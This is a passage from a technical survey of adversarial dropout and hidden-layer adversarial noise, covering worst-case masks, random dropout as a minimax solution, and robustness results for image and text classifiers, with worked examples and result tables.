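The adversary can instead drop one feature. Park and colleagues multiply each feature by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and drop the feature with the lowest (most negative) product. This amounts to estimating the change in the loss as 2e·xⱼwⱼ and ignoring the squared term.

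| Feature dropped | Contribution xⱼwⱼ | Estimated change in loss | New residual | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The gradient rule drops feature 1, but dropping feature 2 does almost twice as much damage. For feature 2, the gradient estimate is a fall in loss of 4, from 0.25 to −3.75, which is impossible because a squared loss can't be negative. As feature 2 is scaled down to zero, the residual shrinks at first, but then passes through zero and ends at −3.5.

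Additive noise avoids this problem because it can move the residual equally far up or down. The most harmful noise therefore always pushes the residual further from zero, and the sign of the gradient gives that direction. A mask usually can't move the residual equally far both ways. In the example, dropping one feature can raise the residual by at most 2 but lower it by 4. The gradient shows which direction is harmful at first, but not how far the mask can move the residual in the other direction.

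The condition for failure is simple. Let A be the sum of the k largest contributions with the same sign as the residual, and B the sum of the k largest with the opposite sign, both in absolute value. (If fewer than k contributions have a given sign, the sum takes all of them.) Dropping the first group gives a residual of size |e| + A, and dropping the second can give one of size B − |e|. The gradient rule picks the wrong group when

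B > A + 2|e|

In the example, 4 is greater than 2 + 1. With the contributions fixed, the rule is more likely to fail when the residual is small, so it is least reliable on data points that the model already fits well. In linear regression the remedy takes little computation, because it only requires calculating the loss for both groups and taking the larger.

The error also affects the penalty Park and colleagues derive. They write its middle term as a sum of absolute values, which is correct for the features their rule selects. But for the true worst mask, the middle term can be negative. Dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 12.25, whereas the formula with absolute values would give 0.25 + 4 + 16 = 20.25.

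### Changing the units

Because the additive penalty ignores the scale of the features, it depends on the units they are measured in. Suppose feature 2 in the example is a length of 4 metres. In centimetres its value is 400, and a weight of −0.01 keeps every prediction the same. The absolute weights now sum to 2.26 instead of 3.25, so additive noise with δ = 0.1 raises the loss to only 0.53. The model is no more robust than before, because a budget of 0.1 now lets the noise change the length by one millimetre instead of ten centimetres.

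The numbers for masks don't change, because feature 2 still contributes −4. Masks therefore work with features in any mixture of units, while additive noise needs either a common scale or a separate budget for each feature. Hidden activations, unlike pixels, generally don't share a scale.

A budget proportional to each feature's value would remove this difference. If the noise on feature j may be at most δ|xⱼ|, the worst loss is (|e| + δ Σ|xⱼwⱼ|)², which no longer depends on the units each feature is measured in. The noise is then multiplicative, scaling each feature by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The gradient still finds the worst case because the noise can either increase or decrease each feature's contribution. The gradient rule therefore fails for masks because they can only shrink a contribution, not because they multiply.

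### Worst-case deletion in classifiers

Training against the worst deletion of features is older than adversarial dropout. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) wanted classifiers that keep working when a sensor fails or when the words that give spam away disappear from it. They assumed that, for each data point, an adversary sets to zero the K features whose deletion does the most harm. Without a limit on K, the adversary could delete every feature and leave nothing to learn from.

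Their classifier has labels y = ±1 and uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(x·w)). This loss is zero when the score x·w has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows as y(x·w) falls below 1. The worst deletion removes the K features with the largest values of y·wⱼxⱼ, which contribute most to the correct answer. Ranking the features one by one gives the exact worst case because the hinge loss increases only when the score moves in the wrong direction. The ranking fails in regression because squared loss penalizes errors in both directions.

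Because the worst deletion has a simple form, Globerson and Roweis could turn training into a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. The program needs far more variables than an ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM), roughly the number of data points times the number of features. They considered it feasible for about a thousand of each. An adversary who must delete the same features from every data point is weaker, but its worst deletion is harder to compute because it can't be found separately for each data point.

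Globerson and Roweis compared their classifier with an SVM on synthetic data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test data, the SVM's error rose while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant. They also trained both on pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 examples per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at test time. Their method again lost less accuracy than the SVM. In training, the adversary deleted 50 pixels from a "five" to make it look as much as possible like a "three".

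On a public set of emails, their classifier beat the SVM even when no words were missing. On emails from one researcher's own mailbox, it beat the SVM with up to 20 terms deleted. Beyond that, neither method did better than always guessing the more common class.

These experiments don't measure robustness to an adversary. In the digit tests the deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose K using held-out data that also had random deletions. For one pair of digits with 50 deleted pixels, performance improved only up to K = 25, which fits the fact that a worst-case deletion does more damage than a random one of the same size.

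van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, argue that worst-case deletion of features is much rarer in practice than random deletion, and that training against it is complex and expensive. Globerson and Roweis had argued for the worst-case approach because nobody knows in advance how features will go missing, and it needs no assumption about that. Which argument is stronger depends on the application. The first fits sensors, which mostly don't fail in the most harmful combination, and the second fits spam filtering, because spammers change their wording in response to filters.

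### The average loss under random dropout

As in Mianjy and Arora's deeper linear networks, the penalty from random dropout under squared loss is the variance that it causes in the output. If training drops each feature with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), the formula of van der Maaten and colleagues gives an average loss for one data point of

e² + p/(1 − p) · Σ (xⱼwⱼ)²

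where the sum runs over all features. Unlike the worst-mask penalty, this one includes every feature and doesn't depend on the residual. In the example, the squared contributions sum to 4 + 16 + 1 = 21. With p = 0.1, the average loss is 0.25 + 21/9, or about 2.58.

### Random dropout as the answer to an adversary

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* that random dropout is the best response to an adversary. Their theorem covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, in which the distribution of y depends on the features through a single weighted sum. The loss is again the negative log-probability of y, which for linear regression amounts to squared loss.

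The adversary multiplies each feature j by a random factor ξⱼ and may choose the distribution of that factor, under these constraints:

- Each factor lies between 0 and 1/(1 − p).
- Each factor has an average of 1.
- The factors are independent of one another and of the data.

Blanchet and colleagues show that the most harmful choice is dropout noise, in which each factor is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Training with random dropout is therefore the minimax solution, which minimises the highest average loss this adversary can cause.

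The proof uses the fact that the loss is a convex function of each factor ξⱼ when the others are held fixed, meaning that its graph never lies above the straight line between two of its points. Among all distributions on an interval with a given mean, a convex function has its highest average under the one that puts all its probability on the two endpoints. Replacing the factors' distributions one at a time with this two-point distribution therefore never lowers the average loss, and the end result is dropout noise. A shorter argument works for squared loss, because the adversary can affect the average loss only through the variance of each factor, and p/(1 − p) is the largest variance that the constraints allow.

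The same noise is worst for every choice of weights, so knowing the weights doesn't help the adversary, but in adversarial training the worst noise changes with the weights.

The constraints make this adversary much weaker than the one in adversarial dropout. It can't pick the features that matter for a particular data point, and it can't coordinate the factors. In the example with p = 0.1, an adversary free to set the factors after seeing the data point would set them to 0 for features 1 and 3 and to 1.11 for feature 2. The loss would then be about 15.6, whereas the theorem applies to the average loss, which is 2.58. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random dropout protects against the worst mask.

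It does guarantee that the average loss on new data is no higher than the dropout loss in training, provided that the new data differ from the training data only by multiplicative noise of the permitted kind. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that real test data generally differ in other ways, so they instead make p proportional to 1/√n for n data points, with a constant chosen so that the dropout loss in training exceeds the true expected loss with a set probability. In simulations with ten features and 1,000 data points, they set that probability at 90%, and the training loss exceeded the true loss 88% of the time. The figure was 52% when they chose p by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out data, and 40% for ordinary least squares. Their choice of p therefore makes the training loss a more cautious estimate of the true loss, but these results aren't evidence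 that it gives better predictions.

### From fixed features to networks

The theorem also applies to the last hidden layer of a neural network if the output is a generalised linear model of that layer. The layer's activations then play the role of the features, and dropout is again the most harmful noise an adversary can multiply them by under the same constraints. Blanchet and colleagues found no general result for multiplicative noise on the network's input, and offer only a heuristic argument for very small noise, based on a first-order approximation of the network. The proof needs the loss to be convex in the noise, but activation functions between the noise and the output can make it non-convex, so the theorem gives no general guarantee for dropout in earlier layers either.

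The additive formula also extends to models that first transform the input into a fixed, possibly infinite, list of features and then take a weighted sum of them (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*). If the noise acts on the features and has a Euclidean length of at most δ, the worst squared loss is again (|e| + δ‖w‖)², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Noise on the input passes through the transformation, which is usually non-linear, so finding the worst case is generally intractable.

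Here robustness to hidden noise implies robustness to input noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the worst loss under feature noise is at least as high as the worst loss under any input change that moves the features by no more than δ. The bound can be very loose, because most feature noise corresponds to no possible input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods that worked in feature space, calling their bounds often over-conservative, and approximates the worst input noise instead.

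## Adversarial dropout: training against the worst mask

The worst mask is harder to find in a deep network than in linear regression, so Park and colleagues use a fast approximation. They wanted to reduce mistakes on new, unaltered data, especially when few training examples have labels. Their experiments therefore measure accuracy on unaltered data rather than resistance to attackers.

### The loss

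Each training step starts with an ordinary random mask εˢ on one hidden layer. Among the masks close to εˢ, the algorithm looks for the adversarial mask εᵃ, which moves the network's prediction f(x, ε) furthest from a target. The network then trains on

ℓ(y, f(x, εˢ)) + λ · D(target, f(x, εᵃ))

The first term is the usual loss under random dropout. D measures the distance between two predictions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

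In supervised adversarial dropout, the target is the correct label, so the penalty is a second loss, computed with some of the network's most useful units dropped. Park and colleagues argue that this lets the network train units that had contributed little.

In virtual adversarial dropout, the target is the network's own prediction under the random mask, f(x, εˢ), so the method needs no labels, like the virtual adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues. It is a variation on the Π model of Laine and Aila, which draws two random masks and penalises the distance between the two predictions. Park and colleagues replace one of the random masks with an adversarial one. To measure the distance, they tried both the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure for probabilities, and the squared difference.

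### How many units may change

Without a limit, the worst mask could switch off the whole layer, and backpropagation could not train the layers below. Park and colleagues therefore require

‖εˢ − ε‖₂ ≤ δH

where H is the number of units in the layer and δ is a small fraction. They describe this as a limit on how many units differ between the two masks, but as in their regression formula, the norm is only the square root of that number. With H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 5, so the formula as printed allows 25 flips, while a count would allow 5.

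The appendix shows that Park and colleagues meant the limit to be a count of changes. For a layer of 2,048 units with δ = 0.005, they describe 10 changes, but the printed formula would allow 104. For a layer of 128 units with δ = 0.05, they describe 6, but the formula would allow 40. Anyone who implements the formula literally trains against a much stronger adversary. Once δ reaches 1/√H, which is 0.1 for 100 units, the printed formula sets no limit.

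### The search

Even with at most six changes among 128 units, there are about 5.7 billion possible masks for every image. The search avoids trying them out by using a first-order approximation:

1. Let the mask entries take any value between 0 and 1, so that D has a gradient with respect to them.
2. Compute this gradient at the all-ones mask, where every unit is on. For unit i it is Jᵢ = hᵢ · ∂D/∂hᵢ, the activation times the gradient with respect to the activation. One pass of backpropagation gives the value for every unit.
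3. Rank the units by the absolute value of Jᵢ.
4. Start from the random mask and go down the ranking. Switch a unit on if it is off and Jᵢ is positive, and switch it off if it is on and Jᵢ is negative.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or no remaining flip would increase the estimated distance.

Park and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Every flip uses the same share of the budget, so making the flips in ranked order solves the approximate problem exactly, and any error comes from the approximation.

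As an example, take a last hidden layer with five units and a choice between two classes. The output is the sum of the units' contributions, and the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−output)). In the supervised variant, with a budget of two flips, the search gives:

| Unit | Contribution | Random mask | Jᵢ | Adversarial mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | on | −0.23 | off |
| 2 | −1 | off | 0.08 | on |
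| 3 | 2 | off | −0.15 | off |
| 4 | −1.5 | on | 0.11 | on |
| 5 | 0 | on | 0 | on |

Unit 1 ranks highest, and the search switches it off. Units 3 and 4 come next, but they are already in their harmful states, so the search switches on unit 2, which counts against the correct class. This uses up the budget. The output falls from 1.5 to −2.5, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 2.58; no other pair of flips raises the loss more.

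### Why the search uses the all-ones mask

The search starts at a random mask, but in the virtual variant the gradient there is zero because the target is the prediction under that same mask. The gradient in virtual adversarial training is also zero when there is no noise. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the curvature, while Park and colleagues still use the gradient but compute it at the all-ones mask.

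This avoids the zero, but it can send the search in the wrong direction. In the example, the output is 2.5 with every unit on and 1.5 under the random mask. At the all-ones mask, raising the output further increases the distance, so the virtual variant switches unit 3 on and unit 4 off, which gives an output of 5 and a KL divergence of 0.44. The two flips from the supervised variant lower the output to −2.5, for a divergence of 1.65, almost four times as much. The gradient fails here for the same reason as in linear regression, and computing the distance for the best flips in each direction would again fix the problem. Park and colleagues don't report how close their masks come to the true worst case in trained networks.

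Random noise elsewhere in the network can also keep the gradient from vanishing, as an earlier version of the paper points out, because the two predictions then differ even under the same mask. The experiments with colour images depend on this noise. Park and colleagues started from the full layer and dropped six units, so εˢ was itself the all-ones mask, and only the random noise on the input and in earlier layers could produce a gradient. The search therefore favoured flips that widened the gap the noise had already created between the two predictions.

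*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes a slightly different search, which compares the predictions with and without the random mask and takes the gradient at the random mask. These two predictions normally differ, so this version avoids the zero gradient too.

### Error on clean images

For MNIST, Park and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers eight times per method. With all 60,000 labels, supervised adversarial dropout had a test error of 0.46%, compared with 0.51% for input-space adversarial training and 0.53% for ordinary dropout. The difference between the two adversarial methods is about five images out of 10,000. With only 1,000 labels, the error was 0.99% for virtual adversarial dropout, 1.00% for the Π model and 1.35% for virtual adversarial training. Choosing the mask adversarially therefore made no measurable difference compared with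 the Π model.

The other experiments used networks with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives each method's average test error, in percent, over five runs.

| Method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | SVHN, all labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-10, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π model | 4.35 | 2.53 | 12.62 | 5.77 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 3.74 | 2.69 | 11.96 | 5.65 |
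| Supervised adversarial dropout | – | 2.46 | – | 5.46 |
| Virtual adversarial dropout, KL | 4.16 | 2.31 | 11.68 | 5.27 |
| Virtual adversarial dropout, squared | 4.26 | 2.37 | 11.32 | 5.24 |
| Input noise and masks, KL | 3.55 | 2.23 | 10.07 | 4.40 |
| Input noise and masks, squared | 3.55 | 2.34 | 9.22 | 4.73 |

The comparison with the Π model comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing the mask adversarially, and virtual adversarial dropout has the lower error in every column. The results against adversarial input noise are mixed. Adversarial masks had lower error when all the images had labels, but higher error on SVHN with 1,000 labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, masks alone had an error of 11.32%. Park and colleagues got 11.96% from their own implementation of virtual adversarial training, but Miyato and colleagues had reported 10.55% for their method.

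All these figures are for clean images, so they show better generalisation, not robustness to attacks. They also do not test Park and colleagues' suggestion that masks on several layers could act as a non-linear perturbation, because the search controlled only one layer in each network, and any dropout on earlier layers was random. In the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks, the controlled layer was the one of 128 units just before the final weighted sums. In the MNIST network, two fully connected layers follow the mask, although the main text says that the mask is on the final hidden layer. The appendix lists no activation function between those two layers. If there was none, the masks acted linearly on the class scores there too.

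### Sparser activations

To see what adversarial dropout changes inside a network, Park and colleagues trained autoencoders with 256 hidden units on MNIST. An autoencoder turns an image into hidden activations and reconstructs the image from them. On 1,000 test images, adversarial dropout produced fewer highly active units and a lower average activation than random dropout or no dropout, with similar reconstruction errors. Park and colleagues call this a sparser network. They also found fewer dead units, which stay at zero for many inputs. Both findings can hold if most units respond to some images but only a few respond strongly to any one image.

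The size of the activations is a weak measure of sparsity, though, because rescaling the weights can shrink every activation without changing what the network computes or how it responds to masks. The share of units at exactly zero wouldn't have this problem. The analysis also covers only autoencoders, so it offers a possible explanation for the classifiers' lower error but doesn't test it.

### One mask at every time step

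A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, masked this hidden state:

hₜ = σ(xₜW + (hₜ₋₁ ⊙ ε)U + b)

Here xₜ is the item at step t, W and U are weights, b is a constant and σ is the activation function. The same mask ε is used at every step, because masks that change from step to step disrupt the network's memory. Unrolled over time, the network has one layer for each item in the sequence, so this is a case of masks on several layers, except that the adversary must use the same mask on every layer.

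Applying the same mask at every step makes the first-order approximation less reliable. Suppose a unit carries a value v through ten steps. If its mask entry is ε, the value at the end is vε¹⁰. The gradient with respect to ε at ε = 1 is 10v, so the approximation predicts that switching the unit off will lower the result by 10v, when the true drop is only v.

Park and colleagues noted that the estimated influences are unstable when units flip, so they divided the search into K rounds. Each round recomputes the influences at the current mask and allows the search to use another 1/K of the budget. One round corresponds to the original search, and computation grows in proportion to K. The base mask is now the full network, where the gradient would again be zero, so in the image experiments the search starts from a mask with one randomly chosen unit flipped. The text experiments don't need this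 because they apply random dropout to the numbers that represent the words.

They tried one and two rounds on four classification tasks. Two use MNIST images, which the network reads one pixel at a time over 784 steps, in the normal order or in a fixed scrambled order. The other two classify reviews of films (IMDB) and electronic products (Elec) as positive or negative. The table shows test error in percent. Fraternal dropout is a recurrent version of the Π model.

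| Method | MNIST, normal order | MNIST, scrambled | IMDB | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout | 0.721 | 5.218 | 7.042 | 6.114 |
| Fraternal dropout | 0.720 | 5.121 | 6.349 | 5.785 |
| Adversarial dropout, one round | 0.705 | 5.046 | 6.155 | 5.622 |
| Adversarial dropout, two rounds | 0.644 | 5.030 | 6.005 | 5.603 |

The second round reduced the error by 0.15 points on IMDB, about three times the spread between runs. On MNIST in normal order, it reduced the error by 0.06 points, only slightly more than the spread. On the other two tasks, the gain was smaller than the spread. A better search for the worst mask can therefore improve the trained network, but not on every task.

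On the review tasks, Park and colleagues also tried masking only the last hidden state, as in the original method. The error was 6.47% on IMDB and 5.78% on Elec, both higher than with one round of search on the recurrent connection. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing masks on one layer with masks on many. The comparison doesn't show that cross terms between layers caused the improvement, because turning a unit off at every step also disturbs the network much more than turning it off once.

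The method also worked for predicting the next word in a text. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it lowered the perplexity from 56.8 with fraternal dropout to 56.4, and on WikiText-2 from 64.1 to 63.4. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word.)

In one experiment, Park and colleagues tested robustness to masks by applying 500 random and 500 adversarial masks to networks trained on MNIST images read one pixel at a time. Networks trained with random dropout were less accurate under adversarial masks than under random ones. Fraternal dropout improved accuracy under adversarial masks, and adversarial dropout improved it further. The search for adversarial masks repeatedly selected certain units in networks trained with the other methods, but it selected units evenly across the layer after training with adversarial dropout.

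### How the penalties compare

Random dropout trains a network under many masks but tests it under only one, the average mask. Several penalties aim to reduce the resulting gap. Expectation-linear dropout penalises the average distance between the prediction under the average mask and the prediction under a random mask. Fraternal dropout penalises the average distance between the predictions under two random masks. Adversarial dropout, with the average mask as its base, penalises the distance to the prediction under the worst mask. Park and colleagues prove that

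¼ · fraternal penalty ≤ expectation-linear penalty ≤ adversarial penalty

The second inequality holds because the largest distance in a set can't be smaller than the average. It requires every random mask to be within the adversary's budget, which was not the case in the MNIST comparison. The adversary could change up to three of the 100 hidden units, while random dropout at a rate of 0.1 switches off ten on average. Fewer than 1% of the random masks switch off three or fewer.

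A larger penalty isn't necessarily better either. Park and colleagues write that the size of their penalty suggests robustness but slow learning, and that researchers often choose among such penalties by trying several.

They also show that the adversarial penalty for squared distance, averaged over random base masks, equals the variance of the predictions under random masks, plus the variance under the corresponding adversarial masks, minus twice the covariance between the two sets of predictions, plus the squared distance between their averages. Fraternal dropout already reduces the variance under random masks. Reducing the distance between the averages can raise the training error, because it pulls the base network's predictions towards the poor predictions of the adversarially masked network, but it can also limit overfitting.

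### Masking whole channels

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Neighbouring activations in a channel tend to be similar, so switching off one of them removes little information. *Drop to Adapt* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore switches off whole channels. The *Supplementary Material for Drop to Adapt* (2019) derives the influence of a channel as the sum of the influences of its activations. The budget limits how many channels may change, typically to between 1% and 5% of them.

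Lee and colleagues use these masks for domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled images of one kind and must work on unlabelled images of another. In one experiment the labelled images came from a video game and the unlabelled ones from real streets. The virtual variant suits this task because it needs no labels. If a mask changes the predicted class of an unlabelled image, training moves the boundary between the classes away from that image. This is meant to leave the boundary where there are few images.

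The method masks channels in the feature extractor and individual units in the classifier that follows. It chooses the two masks separately, each with its own search and penalty. In most experiments, Lee and colleagues also increase the budget gradually from zero, so the network trains on weak masks first. In some cases this increase takes 80 of the 90 passes through the training data. They report competitive results on several image classification benchmarks.

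Despite its similar name, *Adversarial Dropout Regularization* (2017), also a method for domain adaptation, uses random masks rather than the worst-case mask. It trains a critic network to be sensitive to dropout noise and the feature extractor to produce features that withstand that noise.

More recent work has applied worst-case masks to other parts of a network's computation. *EdgeMask-DG* (2026) masks connections in graphs, which represent data as points joined by edges, so that a classifier also works on graphs from new sources. It trains a second network to produce the harmful masks instead of ranking edges by their gradients. The mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, with a limit on their average.

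### Input noise and masks together

Park and colleagues call virtual adversarial training and virtual adversarial dropout complementary, and train with both by adding the two penalties. In every setting they report for SVHN and CIFAR-10, a combination of the two gives the lowest error. The gain is largest on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where the error is 9.22% with both, 11.32% with masks alone and 11.96% with input noise alone. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, adding masks to input noise lowers the error only from 3.74% to 3.55%.

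The results for text are mixed. On IMDB, Park and colleagues got an error of 5.69% by combining two rounds of mask search with noise on the words' representations, compared with 6.01% for masks alone and 5.91% for noise alone. On Elec, the combination had an error of 5.62%, no better than the 5.60% for masks alone or the 5.61% for noise alone.

Lee and colleagues also describe the two as complementary, but their settings suggest that this depends on the task. They tuned the weight of the input-noise penalty on a small set of labelled images from the target domain, and chose a positive weight in five of eight experiments and zero in the other three. In one of those three, semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), they found that input noise hindered learning.

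Neither the image nor the text experiments combine input noise with a penalty on random masks, such as the one in the Π model or fraternal dropout. So they show that a mask penalty can add to the benefit of input noise, but not that the mask has to be adversarial.

### Attacks on the input

A brief search of the literature up to 2026 found no test of adversarial dropout against attacks on the input. *Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2020) tests other forms of dropout against such attacks, with the attacker knowing the network's weights. Its proposed method groups similar features and adjusts the dropout rate for each group. The paper reports that this improves robustness in some cases, but does not compare the method with adversarial dropout.

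Adversarial dropout alone may not protect against input noise. The masks in the CIFAR-10 experiments switch off six of 128 units completely, whereas an attack on the pixels can shift all 128 slightly. Such an attack can also activate a ReLU unit that was at zero, which no mask on that layer can do. A network trained with both penalties might well withstand some input attacks, but its training already includes worst-case input noise, so a fair test would have to compare it with a network trained on that noise alone.

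## Additive noise in the hidden layers of image classifiers

An attack on an image's pixels causes small shifts in a network's hidden layers. Unlike the masks used in adversarial dropout, additive noise on a hidden layer can imitate these shifts, so it is a more natural candidate for a defence against such attacks. Three studies from 2017 to 2021 tested how much it helps image classifiers.

### Gradients from the previous batch

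Training on adversarial noise usually takes two passes of backpropagation per step, one to find the noise and one to train on it. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, avoided the extra pass by reusing gradients from the previous batch. Ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations. Their method stores the signs of these gradients, multiplies them by a small factor, and adds them to the activations of the next batch of images. The factor for each layer is proportional to the range of that layer's gradients.

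The noise for each image therefore comes from a different image, usually of another class. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that this pushes the activations towards a wrong class, but the formula doesn't obviously do that. If the earlier image shows a frog, the stored gradient points away from "frog", which need not make a picture of a truck harder to classify.

Adding the old gradients to all layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.1, reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%. The network had been trained without adversarial noise. Attacking only the input with the fast gradient sign method, at the same nominal budget, reduced accuracy to 41.6%, and adding the old gradients to the input alone made almost no difference. So a direction that harms one image tends to harm others too when it is applied throughout the hidden layers, but not when it is applied to the pixels.

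Sankaranarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy on clean images. Their method raised it from 91.5% to 94.1% for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet for AlexNet, an older and smaller design. They also tested robustness to the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent for different attack budgets.

| Noise in training | Clean | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
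|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| Input | 88.7 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| Hidden layers, current gradients | 90.9 | 87.8 | 79.7 | 69.9 |
| Hidden layers, previous gradients | 91.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

Hidden noise alone gave most of the protection that input noise did. It gave slightly more protection than input noise at the smallest budget, but was almost nine points behind at a budget of 0.1. Using old gradients instead of current ones lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

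An analysis of a smaller network suggests a reason for the trade-off. Training on input noise made that network less sensitive to changes in every direction, whereas training on hidden noise mainly reduced its sensitivity in directions that already had little influence. With hidden noise, the network stayed sensitive in the directions needed to tell images apart.

The table from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues is evidence of robustness only to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. They did not try projected gradient descent, and Mądry and colleagues found that a network can resist the first attack and still have no robustness to the second.

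### How much noise a hidden layer should withstand

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, started with networks already trained with Mądry and colleagues' input-space method. They split each network f at a hidden layer into a lower part h, which turns an image x into activations, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into class scores. They then attacked g by adding noise to h(x).

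Such an attack needs a budget, and a hidden layer has no natural one. For pixels, people can at least check whether the noise is visible. Kumari and colleagues derived the hidden budget from the input attack. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent, recorded the largest shift that each attack caused in any unit of the layer, and set the budget in proportion to the average of these shifts:

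budget ∝ average of ‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖∞

This also prevents a network from making the noise relatively small by enlarging its activations, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues had observed. If the activations grow tenfold, so do the shifts caused by the input attack, and the budget grows with them. The training algorithm recomputes the budget throughout training.

With budgets set this way, the upper parts of the networks were less accurate under hidden noise than the whole networks were under input noise. Accuracy generally fell as the noise was added at deeper layers, then recovered somewhat in the last layers. Kumari and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks are still highly vulnerable.

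Part of this difference comes from the budget, which lets every unit move as far as the most affected one, in any combination of directions. An input attack can produce only some of these combinations, as in the small network worked out by hand.

Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the hidden layers' weakness by changing only the input image. Their "latent attack" first finds hidden noise that fools the upper part of the network, then searches within the allowed pixel changes for an image whose activations come as close as possible to the perturbed ones. It was hardly stronger than an ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 47.46% accurate under the latent attack and 47.41% accurate under ten steps of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The latent attack had a clearer advantage only on MNIST, where accuracy was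 90.78%, against 92.52% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It worked best when it targeted the first or second layer, so an attacker who can change only the pixels seems unable to exploit most of the weakness deeper in the network.

### The Lipschitz bound

Kumari and colleagues' case for hardening the upper part nonetheless rests on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If h magnifies changes at most L_h times, and g at most L_g times, then the whole network can't magnify them more than the product:

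L_f ≤ L_g · L_h

Training g to withstand noise should lower L_g. Unless h becomes more sensitive in return, the limit on L_f then falls too.

That is a reason to expect more robustness, but it doesn't guarantee it, because L_f can be well below the limit. In the small network without a ReLU, h turns x into two activations, a = 2x and b = x, and g computes 3a − b. If we measure a hidden change by its largest component, L_h is 2 and L_g is 4, so the limit is 8. The output is 5x, so L_f is only 5. If training changes g to 3a, L_g falls from 4 to 3 and the limit falls from 8 to 6, but the output becomes 6x, so L_f rises from 5 to 6. This happens because the term −b made g more sensitive to arbitrary hidden noise but cancelled part of the effect of a for real inputs.

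Kumari and colleagues point out that the inequality also allows a robust network to have fragile parts. They estimated Lipschitz constants around the test images and found that adversarial training had lowered the constant of the whole network compared with ordinary training, but they found no such pattern in the upper parts.

Stable activations aren't a reliable sign of robustness. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares small MNIST networks after three kinds of adversarial training and measures how far an attack displaces the activations in the last hidden layer. Ranking the defences by how little the activations move can give the opposite order from ranking them by robust accuracy. A displacement reduces robustness only if the layers above it turn it into a wrong answer.

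### Fine-tuning on both kinds of noise

The training method of Kumari and colleagues is short. At each step, projected gradient descent finds the worst noise for the pixels and, separately, the worst noise for one hidden layer. The network then trains on

ω · loss under input noise + (1 − ω) · loss under hidden noise

with ω = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Since the network is already robust to begin with, between one and five passes through the training data were enough.

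They included two controls. One continued with input noise alone. The other replaced the worst-case hidden noise with random Gaussian noise. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, under 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the input. (Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.)

| Dataset | Input noise only | With random hidden noise | With adversarial hidden noise |
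|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 |
| SVHN | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial hidden noise added almost seven points to robust accuracy, while random hidden noise added 0.2. Searching for the worst direction was therefore essential, as it had been for Goodfellow and colleagues on the input. The search also had to be good, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.83% when Kumari and colleagues found the hidden noise with a single gradient step. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet.

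These figures come from the best hidden layer for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, moving the noise deeper improved robustness at first, then reduced it in the last layers. Layer 11, fairly deep in the network, worked best on CIFAR-10, and layer 2 worked best on MNIST. Kumari and colleagues relate this to their earlier measurements, since training helped most where the upper part of the network had been weakest. The exact choice of layer may not matter much, since picking one of four layers at random at every step gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10.

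### The AutoAttack retest

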